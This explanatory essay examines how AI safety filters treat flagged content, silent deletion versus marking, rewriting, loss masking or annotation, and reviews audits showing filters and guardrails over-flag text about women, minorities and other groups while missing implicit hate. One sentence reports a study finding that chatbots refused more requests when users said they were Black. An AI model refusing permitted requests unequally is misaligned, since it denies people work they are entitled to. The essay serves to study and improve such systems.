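# Annotate or delete: what is lost when safety filters remove content silently

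## What can be done with content a safety filter flags

A safety filter is a program that scores content for harm and flags anything that scores above a set threshold. It may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a model trained to sort content into categories) or a large language model following written instructions. AI companies run these filters on the text their models learn from, the human judgements they use to correct those models, the web pages and files an AI agent reads, and posts and chatbot answers before people see them.

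Deleting a flagged item is an obvious choice with a real advantage, since a model that has never read a recipe for a nerve agent is less able to reproduce one. But deletion can also leave no sign that anything was removed. This can affect downstream reasoners, meaning any people or machines that have to draw conclusions from what the filter let through, such as a model in training, an agent halfway through a task, a researcher checking a dataset or a reader of a forum. The missing item makes no difference to some of them, but others will reason wrongly without it, and a small mark in its place might have prevented the mistake. The question is when a trace of the removal matters, and to whom.

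### Where filters act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives a standard account of how developers build a general-purpose model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. Filters act on the raw text used in pretraining, so they affect the model, the developers who adapt it, and the researchers who want to know what went into it.

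Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample conversations, to make it better at a particular job. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers then train the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A filter on this preference data may drop a comparison because one of its two answers is harmful. The reward model then can't learn from that comparison, and neither can the main model, which is trained on the reward model's scores.

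Filters are also used after training. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. A filter may check each page or email before the agent reads it, so both the agent and the user who relies on its work are downstream of the filter. When filters check posts and chatbot answers, those downstream are mostly people: readers, authors whose posts have disappeared, and researchers who later collect what remains.

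### From score to flag

Many filters score a text before deciding whether to flag it. In an example from the documentation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a text scores 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. The filter turns these scores into "true" for hate and "false" for the other three. Such a filter flags an item if its score *s* is above a threshold *t*.

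Under OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the developer of an application decides whether to filter flagged content, send it to a reviewer or act against the account. The same applies to a chatbot's output. The model writes its answer as usual, and it is up to the developer to check the moderation scores before showing the answer to anyone.

A single score can also determine which of several treatments a text gets. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harm from 0 to 5. They kept the safest text unchanged, had a language model rewrite text scored 1 to 3, and turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

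A filter makes an error when it flags a harmless item (a false positive) or misses a harmful one (a false negative). Suppose 50 of 1,000 forum posts are harmful, and a filter flags 60 posts, 40 of which are harmful. This gives 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. The filter's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If a lower threshold makes the filter flag 150 posts, including 48 of the harmful ones, recall rises to 96%, but precision falls to 32% because 102 of the flagged posts are harmless.

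The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Maini and colleagues ran two classifiers and took the higher score, because they wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) mostly chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which balances precision (*P*) against recall (*R*). In the forum example, F1 is 0.73 at the first threshold and 0.48 at the lower one.

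How much harmless content is lost also depends on the size of the item a filter judges. A filter that judges whole documents must either delete a long, otherwise harmless article to remove one bad paragraph or keep both. Rathi and Radford judged single tokens instead. In their tests, which used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, this removed as much of the unwanted ability as document filtering did, with less loss of knowledge in neighbouring subjects such as biology.

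### What becomes of the flagged item

In the sixth post of a hypothetical ten-post forum thread, a user explains how to make a toxic gas from two cleaning products. In the seventh, another user warns against trying this because it put their brother in hospital. The filter flags the sixth post. The options below are ordered from the one that preserves the least to the one that preserves the most.

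Silent removal deletes the post and leaves no marker in its place, so the warning now seems to answer the fifth post, whatever its topic. A later reader doesn't know what the deleted post said or that a post is missing.

Marked removal also deletes the post but leaves a placeholder. A later reader can see where something was removed and, if the placeholder gives a reason, why. Rathi and Radford tried this on training text by replacing the medical content their classifier found with a special token that means "hidden". Keeping all the flagged words from the model this way makes the surrounding sentences somewhat less coherent.

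Quarantine moves a flagged post out of the thread and into a separate store that only named reviewers can access. Ordinary readers see what they would see after a removal, eitherning nothing or a notice that a post was removed, but reviewers can still read the original. A post flagged by mistake can therefore be restored, though someone still has to hold and guard the harmful ones.

Rewriting replaces the flagged text with a safer version. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, describe the aim as keeping a model's knowledge of a topic while discouraging it from acting on the dangerous part. How much knowledge survives depends on the rewriter. In one example from Maini and colleagues, the original web page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with the remark that such postcards were popular souvenirs.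 In the new version, a child asks about a picture on an old postcard, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism. The printed part of the dialogue omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade. It also describes the victims hanging from trees, though the original text mentions no trees. Someone who reads only the new version learns the subject and some of the facts, but cannot tell which details the rewriter dropped or added.

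Loss masking applies only to training. A language model learns by lowering its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each token. With masking, the loss for a text becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gave it, and mₜ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. Flagged tokens drop out as things to predict. They remain on the right of the bar, as context for what follows. In the forum thread, the model gets no practice in writing the sixth post, but it has to predict the warning in the seventh with the sixth in view. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, argue that this forces a model to understand the risky text. The downstream model has therefore read everything, though without direct training in how to reproduce the flagged part. Rathi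 and Radford add a caution: a model that sees the flagged tokens may still build up a usable representation of them.

Annotation leaves the post in place and attaches a tag, a score or a warning, so a later reader can see both the original and the filter's verdict. Maini and colleagues labelled harmful passages in training text by inserting a warning token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. Labels also make conditional training possible, in which a model learns from both good and bad text, each with its own marker, and developers later ask it only for the good kind.

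Labels can be published with a dataset too. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) contains 23.6 billion web documents labelled by topic, type of page, complexity and quality. The labelling took about 90,000 hours of processor time, and anyone can use the labels to write their own filter in minutes. These are not safety labels, but they show that one group can score documents and another can select from them, even at the scale of the web.

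Options that preserve more of a flagged item may also preserve more of its harm. Labeling a stranger's home address, for example, does not make it private. Some material should not even be submitted to a filter. OpenAI, for instance, tells developers never to send known images of child sexual abuse to its moderation service. In such cases the only choice is whether to leave a mark where the content was removed, and any mark has to be vague enough not to reveal what it replaces.

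### Filtering in practice in 2026

Bengio and colleagues consider filtering training data an effective safeguard against some unwanted capabilities, and especially promising for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can undo the safety training with some further training. According to the survey, removing harmful examples before training can protect against this tampering ten times as effectively as defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

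Most of the difficulties Bengio and colleagues list come from having to judge content at scale. Filtering is expensive, filters make errors, and the filtered dataset may be worse for other purposes. The web is multilingual, content moderation carries cultural biases, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Bengio and colleagues also find that developers disclose information about their training data unevenly, though they accept that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding it.

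The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about one large model. Reflection trained Beam, its first open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. The team write that they used automated filtering before pretraining to "detect, remove, or redact content", including unnecessary or undesirable personal data, sensitive identifying details and material "not safe for work". Redaction may leave a visible gap and removal may not, but the passage does not specify which content was redacted and which was removed. It also gives no threshold, count of deleted documents or error rate.

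The team is far more forthcoming about the quality of its data. Removing near-duplicates cut English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, a set of fixed rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. The team also tested a standard set of quality rules on the technical web text it had decided to keep, and found that they would have removed 80–88% of it. It lists corrupt or encrypted PDF files in a table with the reason for each rejection. In programming notebooks, it replaced references to images and other media with a short placeholder, which in effect marks each removal.

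One of the filters for scanned pages looks for pages where the transcription software got stuck repeating text. It has a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and it wrongly flags only 0.06% of sound pages. Roughly one flag in ten is still a mistake, because the fault is so rare that even this tiny share of sound pages makes up a significant part of the flagged pages. The same arithmetic applies to any safety filter that looks for something uncommon.

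Reflection kept some harmful text in safety fine-tuning, although text in the model's pretraining data had been removed or redacted. The fine-tuning conversations include earlier turns that violate the company's policy, but loss masking limits training to the last turn, where the model learns to recover and refuse.

We can only guess why records of quality filtering are so much fuller than records of safety filtering. Better data directly improves a model, so developers have a strong reason to measure quality. Blank pages are also much easier to define than harmful ones. Finally, publishing a count of deleted personal data would reveal how much the company had collected.

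## How safety filters err and whom the errors affect

Developers publish little about their safety filters' mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who run public filters on text they can inspect. These audits show that filters flag harmless text because it mentions certain groups of people or uses their dialect, and that they also miss a good deal of harmful text. The broadest recent audit is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), and some of its most striking figures are easy to misread.

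### Why filters get it wrong

A word list flags words regardless of how they are used in a sentence. Hatebase, for instance, is a list of racist and misogynist terms that researchers have refined for detecting hate speech. When Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran it over ordinary web pages, its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, often found "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or some other animal.

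A classifier weighs the words of a text together, but it can learn the same fault from its training data. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, give the example of "I'm gay", which classifiers often flag because people online so often use "gay" as an insult. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Classifiers can also misjudge unfamiliar text. One trained on the modern web gave higher toxicity scores to Arnett's historical documents when they contained many capital letters, and overreacted to words such as "army" and "fear".

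Language models can take more context into account, but they sometimes rely on the wrong part of it. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), four models changed some of their hate speech classifications when researchers added hints about the speaker's ethnicity.

Some errors begin with the people who label the training examples. For *NLPositionality* (2023), 484 volunteers rated 300 examples from a hate-speech dataset. Participants from racial minorities rated one joking remark about "the yellow man" as hate speech, while white participants were unsure. A dataset that stores only one label per example omits such disagreements, so a classifier trained on it can't learn from them.

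Replacing people with language models does not settle the matter. In one exchange analysed in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a user asks how much a drug mule earns and the answer gives a range in dollars. The researchers measured disagreement among their language-model annotators with the binary entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of "safe" verdicts. H is 0 when all the annotators agree and 1 when they split evenly. For this exchange it was 0.9999, yet the dataset simply records the answer as unsafe.

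Developers also mean different things by harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets and found similar violations under different names, while some datasets recorded only "safe" or "unsafe". The paper merged the categories into 15, but converting the old labels introduced so much noise that it relabelled everything. It accepted a label if three language models gave the same one and sent the remaining cases to human experts.

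Some false positives are deliberate. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list of blocked sites whose compilers favoured recall over precision, accepting that it would include many harmless sites.

### Early cases, 2019 to 2022

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, was an early warning. According to a summary by Hartmann and colleagues, it found that surface features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech than did those of what Sap's group called "White-aligned English". A classifier that learns this correlation will penalise people for writing in African American English.

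The best-known case in pretraining is C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which Google made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. Its builders deleted every document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released a version of the corpus without this filter for comparison. They found that documents associated with Black and Hispanic authors, and documents mentioning sexual orientation, were significantly more likely to be removed, and that many of the removed documents contained nothing offensive.

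Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Albert Xu and colleagues (2021) showing that filtering on identity markers can make a model perform worse for the community concerned. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues likewise found that reducing toxicity made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generated images from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) compares two smaller models, one trained on the filtered data and one on the original. When prompted with "a ceo", the model trained on the original data generated more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data generated almost only men.

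This happened because filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and the word "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

The company corrected the balance by reweighting. In its own toy example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog picture twice in training restores the original balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its probabilities to set the weight:

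w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting restores the proportion of women in the training data by showing the model the surviving pictures of them more often, but the model still learns nothing from the deleted pictures. The method also requires the unfiltered data, so a developer who receives only the filtered set can't use it. OpenAI acknowledged that its filters had removed about 5% of the dataset and that most of those images broke no rule. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less selective for the next model, which increased the amount of training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

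### Four filters and three guardrails on the same sentences

Stranisci and colleagues collected 102,727 English documents from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web and a common source of training data. They tested four filters for pretraining text. Two are word lists, Hatebase and the Shutterstock list. C4's builders had used the Shutterstock list, which contains mostly sexual terms. The other two are classifiers. Dolma's filter was trained on labelled online comments, and HateBERT on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

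They also tested three guardrails, which are language models fine-tuned to judge requests and answers against a written list of harms. The three were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which accompanied an academic safety benchmark. They then looked for names and words that indicate gender or region of origin. For each group, the table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

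| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

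Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures support this for the Shutterstock list and the three guardrails, but Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, because its slurs mostly target other groups, and Dolma and HateBERT flagged the two at nearly the same rate. The largest gap was for Central America. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of those mentions, compared with 26.2% for all other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe.

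Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they do not describe the web as a whole. The 99.3% means that the Shutterstock list flagged nearly every sentence about Central America that any of the four filters flagged, not that nearly every sentence about the region contains a sexual word. This sampling may also explain part of the guardrails' results. If a group's sentences entered the sample mostly through a list of sexual words, a guardrail that reacts to sexual content will flag many of them, regardless of how it responds to mentions of the group itself.

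The guardrails did in fact tend to agree with that list. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of sentences on which two systems agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Between the Shutterstock list and the guardrails it was 0.25 for Llama-Guard and 0.50 for each of the other two. The remaining filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

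The guardrails also disagreed with one another. Agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but Llama-Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Meta based Llama-Guard's categories on its own usage policy, with much weight on privacy and intellectual property, while the other two use broader academic lists. The content a developer deletes therefore depends a good deal on which filter it installs.

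### What two human readers would have kept

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. One of these sentences was a film description mentioning a drag queen who stands in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The students wanted to keep 76 sentences because each contained practical information, which was the most common reason. One of these sentences describes how doctors examine warts. Dolma flagged it, and Qwen3Guard classified it as controversial. The students wanted to keep another 54 sentences because each expressed a political viewpoint.

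If the students were always right, the filters' precision on this sample would be 11.5% and the guardrails' 8.7%. Those figures are not reliable estimates for the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably raised the share of borderline cases. The students also saw single sentences, so a line that looked innocent might have come from a harmful page. And they weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they may have preferred to keep some sentences they found harmful.

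The two students gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences. The kappa was 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, because both kept most of what they read. Their verdicts were most clearly divided on advertisements for sex work. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first pass and say that two annotators cannot represent how judgements of harm vary across cultures.

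### Flagging mentions and flagging them wrongly

A high flag rate for a group can arise even when a filter makes the same errors for everyone. Suppose a share h of the sentences about a group is harmful. If the filter's recall is r and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless sentences, then

flag rate = r·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose a filter flags 80% of harmful sentences (r) and 10% of harmless ones (f), whichever group they are about. If 10% of the sentences about one group are harmful, the filter flags 17% of all sentences about that group. If 30% of the sentences about another group are harmful, it flags 31%. The second rate is almost double the first, although a harmless sentence is equally likely to be flagged in both groups.

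Such differences in h are plausible. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of people mentioned in sentences that safety filters removed. Among Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered text.

A deleted mention is missing from the training data whether or not the filter was right to delete it. The flag rate is therefore the right measure of who disappears from a dataset, provided that it covers all the text. A benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier, published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, provides this measure. They ran seven filters over five samples from the same web snapshot, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up.

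The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For women and men of post-colonial origin, the figures were 3.0% and 1.6%. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective, a widely used moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, removed 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions of each group.

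The safety filters therefore removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men in nearly every comparison, but they kept most mentions of both. These results differ from the 61.4% in the table above mainly because the sentences were chosen differently.

Measuring false positives requires text that someone has already judged harmless. Proebsting and colleagues assembled about 544,000 short online comments and other traditional moderation texts, and about 24,000 longer texts closer to what people generate with AI, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They tested five services on text about nine identity groups. They divided each group's false-positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a result of 2 means the service wrongly flags harmless text about that group at twice the overall rate. For services that return only scores, they compared median scores in the same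 way.

Every service wrongly flagged texts about at least one group more often than average. On the traditional texts, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless items overall, and 2.19 times that share of those about religions other than Christianity. On the AI-oriented texts, Anthropic's Claude model, given a moderation prompt, wrongly flagged about 8% overall but about 25% of texts about men. Perspective's worst ratio was only 1.58, for texts about LGBT people. Proebsting and colleagues see this as evidence that sustained work on the problem helps, since Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, has studied it for years.

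The groups affected were not always minorities. Llama Guard's worst result on the traditional texts was for white people, at 2.33. But the reasons for the flags often followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about sexual orientation, whether straight or LGBT, for sexual content.

These figures depend on what counts as harmless. For films and television, the researchers counted anything with an age rating suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds as harmless. A service with a stricter policy on violence would appear to make errors when it was following its own rules. For the comments, the study relied on human labels, which are subject to the disagreements described above. The study also measured only false positives, so a service that flagged nothing would have had a perfect record.

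### What filters miss

The results of Hartmann and colleagues show the trade-off between missing hateful content and flagging harmless content. On a set of online comments, Google's moderation service missed only 1.8% of the hateful ones but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. On a set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. Perspective had the opposite problem on ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and hateful statements in which the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

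All five services had trouble with this kind of implicit hate, such as a sentence that links people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group. The services also often missed hateful statements about disabled people. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors struggled with text from newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary.

Harmful text also remains in filtered training data. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the Washington Post counted more than 72,000 uses of "swastika" in C4, although the word was on the blocklist.

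Quality filters miss most of what safety filters flag. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one that keeps documents resembling Wikipedia. It removed about 15% of sentences but left roughly nine in ten of those that safety filters had flagged. Combining safety filters catches more, because they flag different content. Profanity-check, another common classifier, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. But each additional filter adds its own false positives.

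Stranisci and colleagues also ran their three guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Two thirds of Llama-Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters were not designed to detect. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 cases of toxicity or harmful representation, which three of the filters do target. It is uncertain how many of these are real misses. The two students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged, so some of the apparent misses are probably false positives from the guardrails.

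### What better classifiers have changed

Newer filters make fewer errors overall. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful examples and their accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95% and 97%. To isolate the effect of a group's name, Wang and Song filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn.

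The apparent bias in false positives shrank considerably when the models were tested on sentences that were identical except for the group named. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless examples about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but on identical sentences the excess was only 3.6 percentage points. Most of GLM's mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves, and the test set includes these for only some groups. People who use such words still lose harmless posts, but more because of how the model handles the slur than because of the group's name.

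The bias in misses has been more persistent. Tencent's Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek's model missed them 4.4 points more often. Researchers reported a similar gap in much simpler classifiers in 2021. The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 classified a statement of loathing for "women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same words about trans people as hatred of a group.

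Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex did not close the gap, and it made Hy4 miss more hatred of immigrants because the definition didn't list them. These results come from artificial sentences and only from models by Chinese developers, so other models may behave differently. But together with the earlier audits, they suggest that filters may remove too many harmless texts that mention women and too few that abuse women.

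Developers now train filters to avoid some known false positives. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guardrail with public weights, includes harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones except in intent. Such training doesn't always help every group. OpenAI had used template sentences to train its moderation service, and Proebsting and colleagues found that on similar templates it produced almost no false positives for most groups, but the rate for LGBT people was still 3.59 times the average. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a similar problem in chatbots themselves, which refused more requests when users said they were Black.

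Human review of uncertain cases would catch only some of these errors. Wang and Song prompted each model for a confidence score. MiniMax's score was at least 90% for 84% of its wrong answers, so a system that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed most of those errors. Comparing models' answers would also miss some errors, because all four models made the same mistake on 26 examples, when chance would predict about three. Nearly all of these were insults or threats that attacked no protected group. The models classified them as hate speech, contrary to the test's labels.

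## What is lost when a removal leaves no trace

Researchers could audit these filters because they ran them on text they already had and could read what the filters flagged. Someone who receives only the filtered text has to infer from it what was removed. Statisticians have long studied this problem in other fields, and their theory explains how useful a trace of the removal is.

### Truncated and censored data

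*Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016), a guide from the statistical software maker Stata, illustrates truncation with a fishing net. Fish smaller than the holes never appear in the catch, so a researcher who measures the catch can't tell how many escaped. Data are censored when the researcher can count the cases beyond some limit but can't measure them, as when a kitchen scale shows the same error for every fish over five kilograms.

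Silent removal truncates a dataset. Marked removal censors it, provided that each deleted item leaves its own mark. Suppose a filter deletes every document with a harm score x above a threshold t, and an analyst wants to know how the scores were distributed in the original dataset. The analyst describes that distribution with a formula f(x; θ) and looks for the value of θ that gives the surviving data the highest likelihood L:

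silent removal: L(θ) = ∏ f(xᵢ; θ) / P(x ≤ t; θ)

marked removal: L(θ) = P(x > t; θ)ᵐ · ∏ f(xᵢ; θ)

The product runs over the surviving documents, and m is the number of placeholders. In the second formula, m is direct evidence of how much of the dataset lay above the threshold. In the first, the analyst must extrapolate from the scores below the threshold, and two distributions that look alike there can differ greatly above it.

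An analyst can use even the first formula only if they know that a filter ran and what its threshold was. Anyone else will treat the remaining data as the whole dataset. According to Stata, estimates that ignore truncation are inconsistent, so collecting more data of the same kind does not correct them.

### Data missing because of their content

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) establishes when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the three standard categories of missing data using a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, some weights are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the surface is recorded each time, the weights are missing at random, because the failures are random within each type of surface. If the scale fails more often with heavy objects, the weights are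 missing not at random.

Write M for the pattern of what is missing, Y_obs for the values the analyst has and Y_mis for those that are gone. The categories are then:

- missing completely at random: P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(M)
- missing at random: P(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(M | Y_obs)
- missing not at random: the probability of M still depends on Y_mis

A safety filter that deletes whole documents belongs in the last category because it removes texts based on their content. Most methods for repairing incomplete data assume one of the easier cases. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025), for example, presents a method that uses machine learning to fill gaps and assumes that the data are missing at random.

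When data are missing not at random (MNAR), *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why they are missing, or testing how much the results change under different assumptions. A developer can help with the first by publishing the filter and its threshold, and with the second by publishing a count of deletions, which limits how extreme the assumptions can be.

Silent removal also erases the record of which values are missing, which Rubin's theory treats as known even in the easy cases. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives a small example. Two people each have two measurements, (10, 3) and (4, 2), and the 3 is missing. The analyst has the numbers 10, 4 and 2 and the pattern (1, 0, 1, 1), where 0 marks the gap. Without the pattern, nobody could tell which measurement each number belongs to.

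In the ten-post forum thread described earlier, the pattern has a 0 in sixth place to mark the missing post. A placeholder preserves that 0, while silent removal erases it. The theory at most permits people to ignore why data are missing, but Seaman and colleagues note that people sometimes misread it as permission to ignore the fact that data are missing.

### A filter on 100,000 documents

Suppose a dataset contains 90,000 documents on topic A and 10,000 on topic B, and 1% of the documents on each topic are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful documents on each topic, but it also wrongly flags 4% of the harmless documents on topic A and 14% on topic B. Audits have found similar gaps between texts about different groups.

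| | Topic A | Topic B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 3,564 | 1,386 | 4,950 |
| Left after deletion | 85,626 | 8,524 | 94,150 |
| Harmful documents among those left | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The filter flags 5,850 documents, of which 900 are harmful, so its precision is 15.4%. If the developer deletes them silently, topic B's share of the dataset falls from 10% to 9.05%. Someone who receives the remaining 94,150 documents has no reason to think that 9.05% is wrong. They could find the 100 harmful documents the filter missed by reading the whole dataset, but they could not find any of the 4,950 harmless ones it deleted.

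If each deleted document leaves a placeholder, the recipient can count 5,850 deletions. If all of those documents were harmless, 0.1% of the original dataset was harmful, and if all of them were harmful, 5.95% was. The true figure, 1%, lies between the two. If the documents are removed silently, the recipient can't set an upper limit on the harmful share, because any number of documents could have been deleted.

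If the placeholders also record the topic, the recipient can see that the filter removed 14.8% of topic B and 4.9% of topic A. The recipient could then reweight the remaining items, as OpenAI did with its images, giving each one on topic B a weight of about 1.17 and each one on topic A a weight of about 1.05. But this would not show whether topic B lost more because it was more harmful or because the filter handled it badly.

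Answering that question requires the flagged documents themselves, though not many of them. If a reviewer reads 400 chosen at random, the margin of error for the filter's precision is

1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The sample would include about 100 documents on topic B, of which about six would be harmful. That is enough to suggest that the filter's flags are less reliable on topic B. A random sample of 400 survivors would tell the reviewer far less. It would probably contain no harmful documents at all, since only about one survivor in 940 is harmful.

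### Selective labels

Deleting flagged documents destroys the evidence that could show the decision to remove them was wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty with bail decisions. A judge who releases a defendant on bail later learns whether the defendant returned for trial. If the judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned. The "labels" in the title are the recorded outcomes.

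Silent removal makes a stricter filter much easier to test than a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment records showed who was right. But there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the software would have approved. Similarly, a developer replacing an old filter can use the surviving documents to test whether a stricter filter would be an improvement, but the documents that a more lenient filter would restore are gone.

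D’Amour explains how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. Count both kinds of error equally, and let Pr(old deletes, new keeps) be the share of documents that the old filter deleted and the new one would have kept. The gap between the best and worst possible result for the new filter is then

2 × Pr(old deletes, new keeps)

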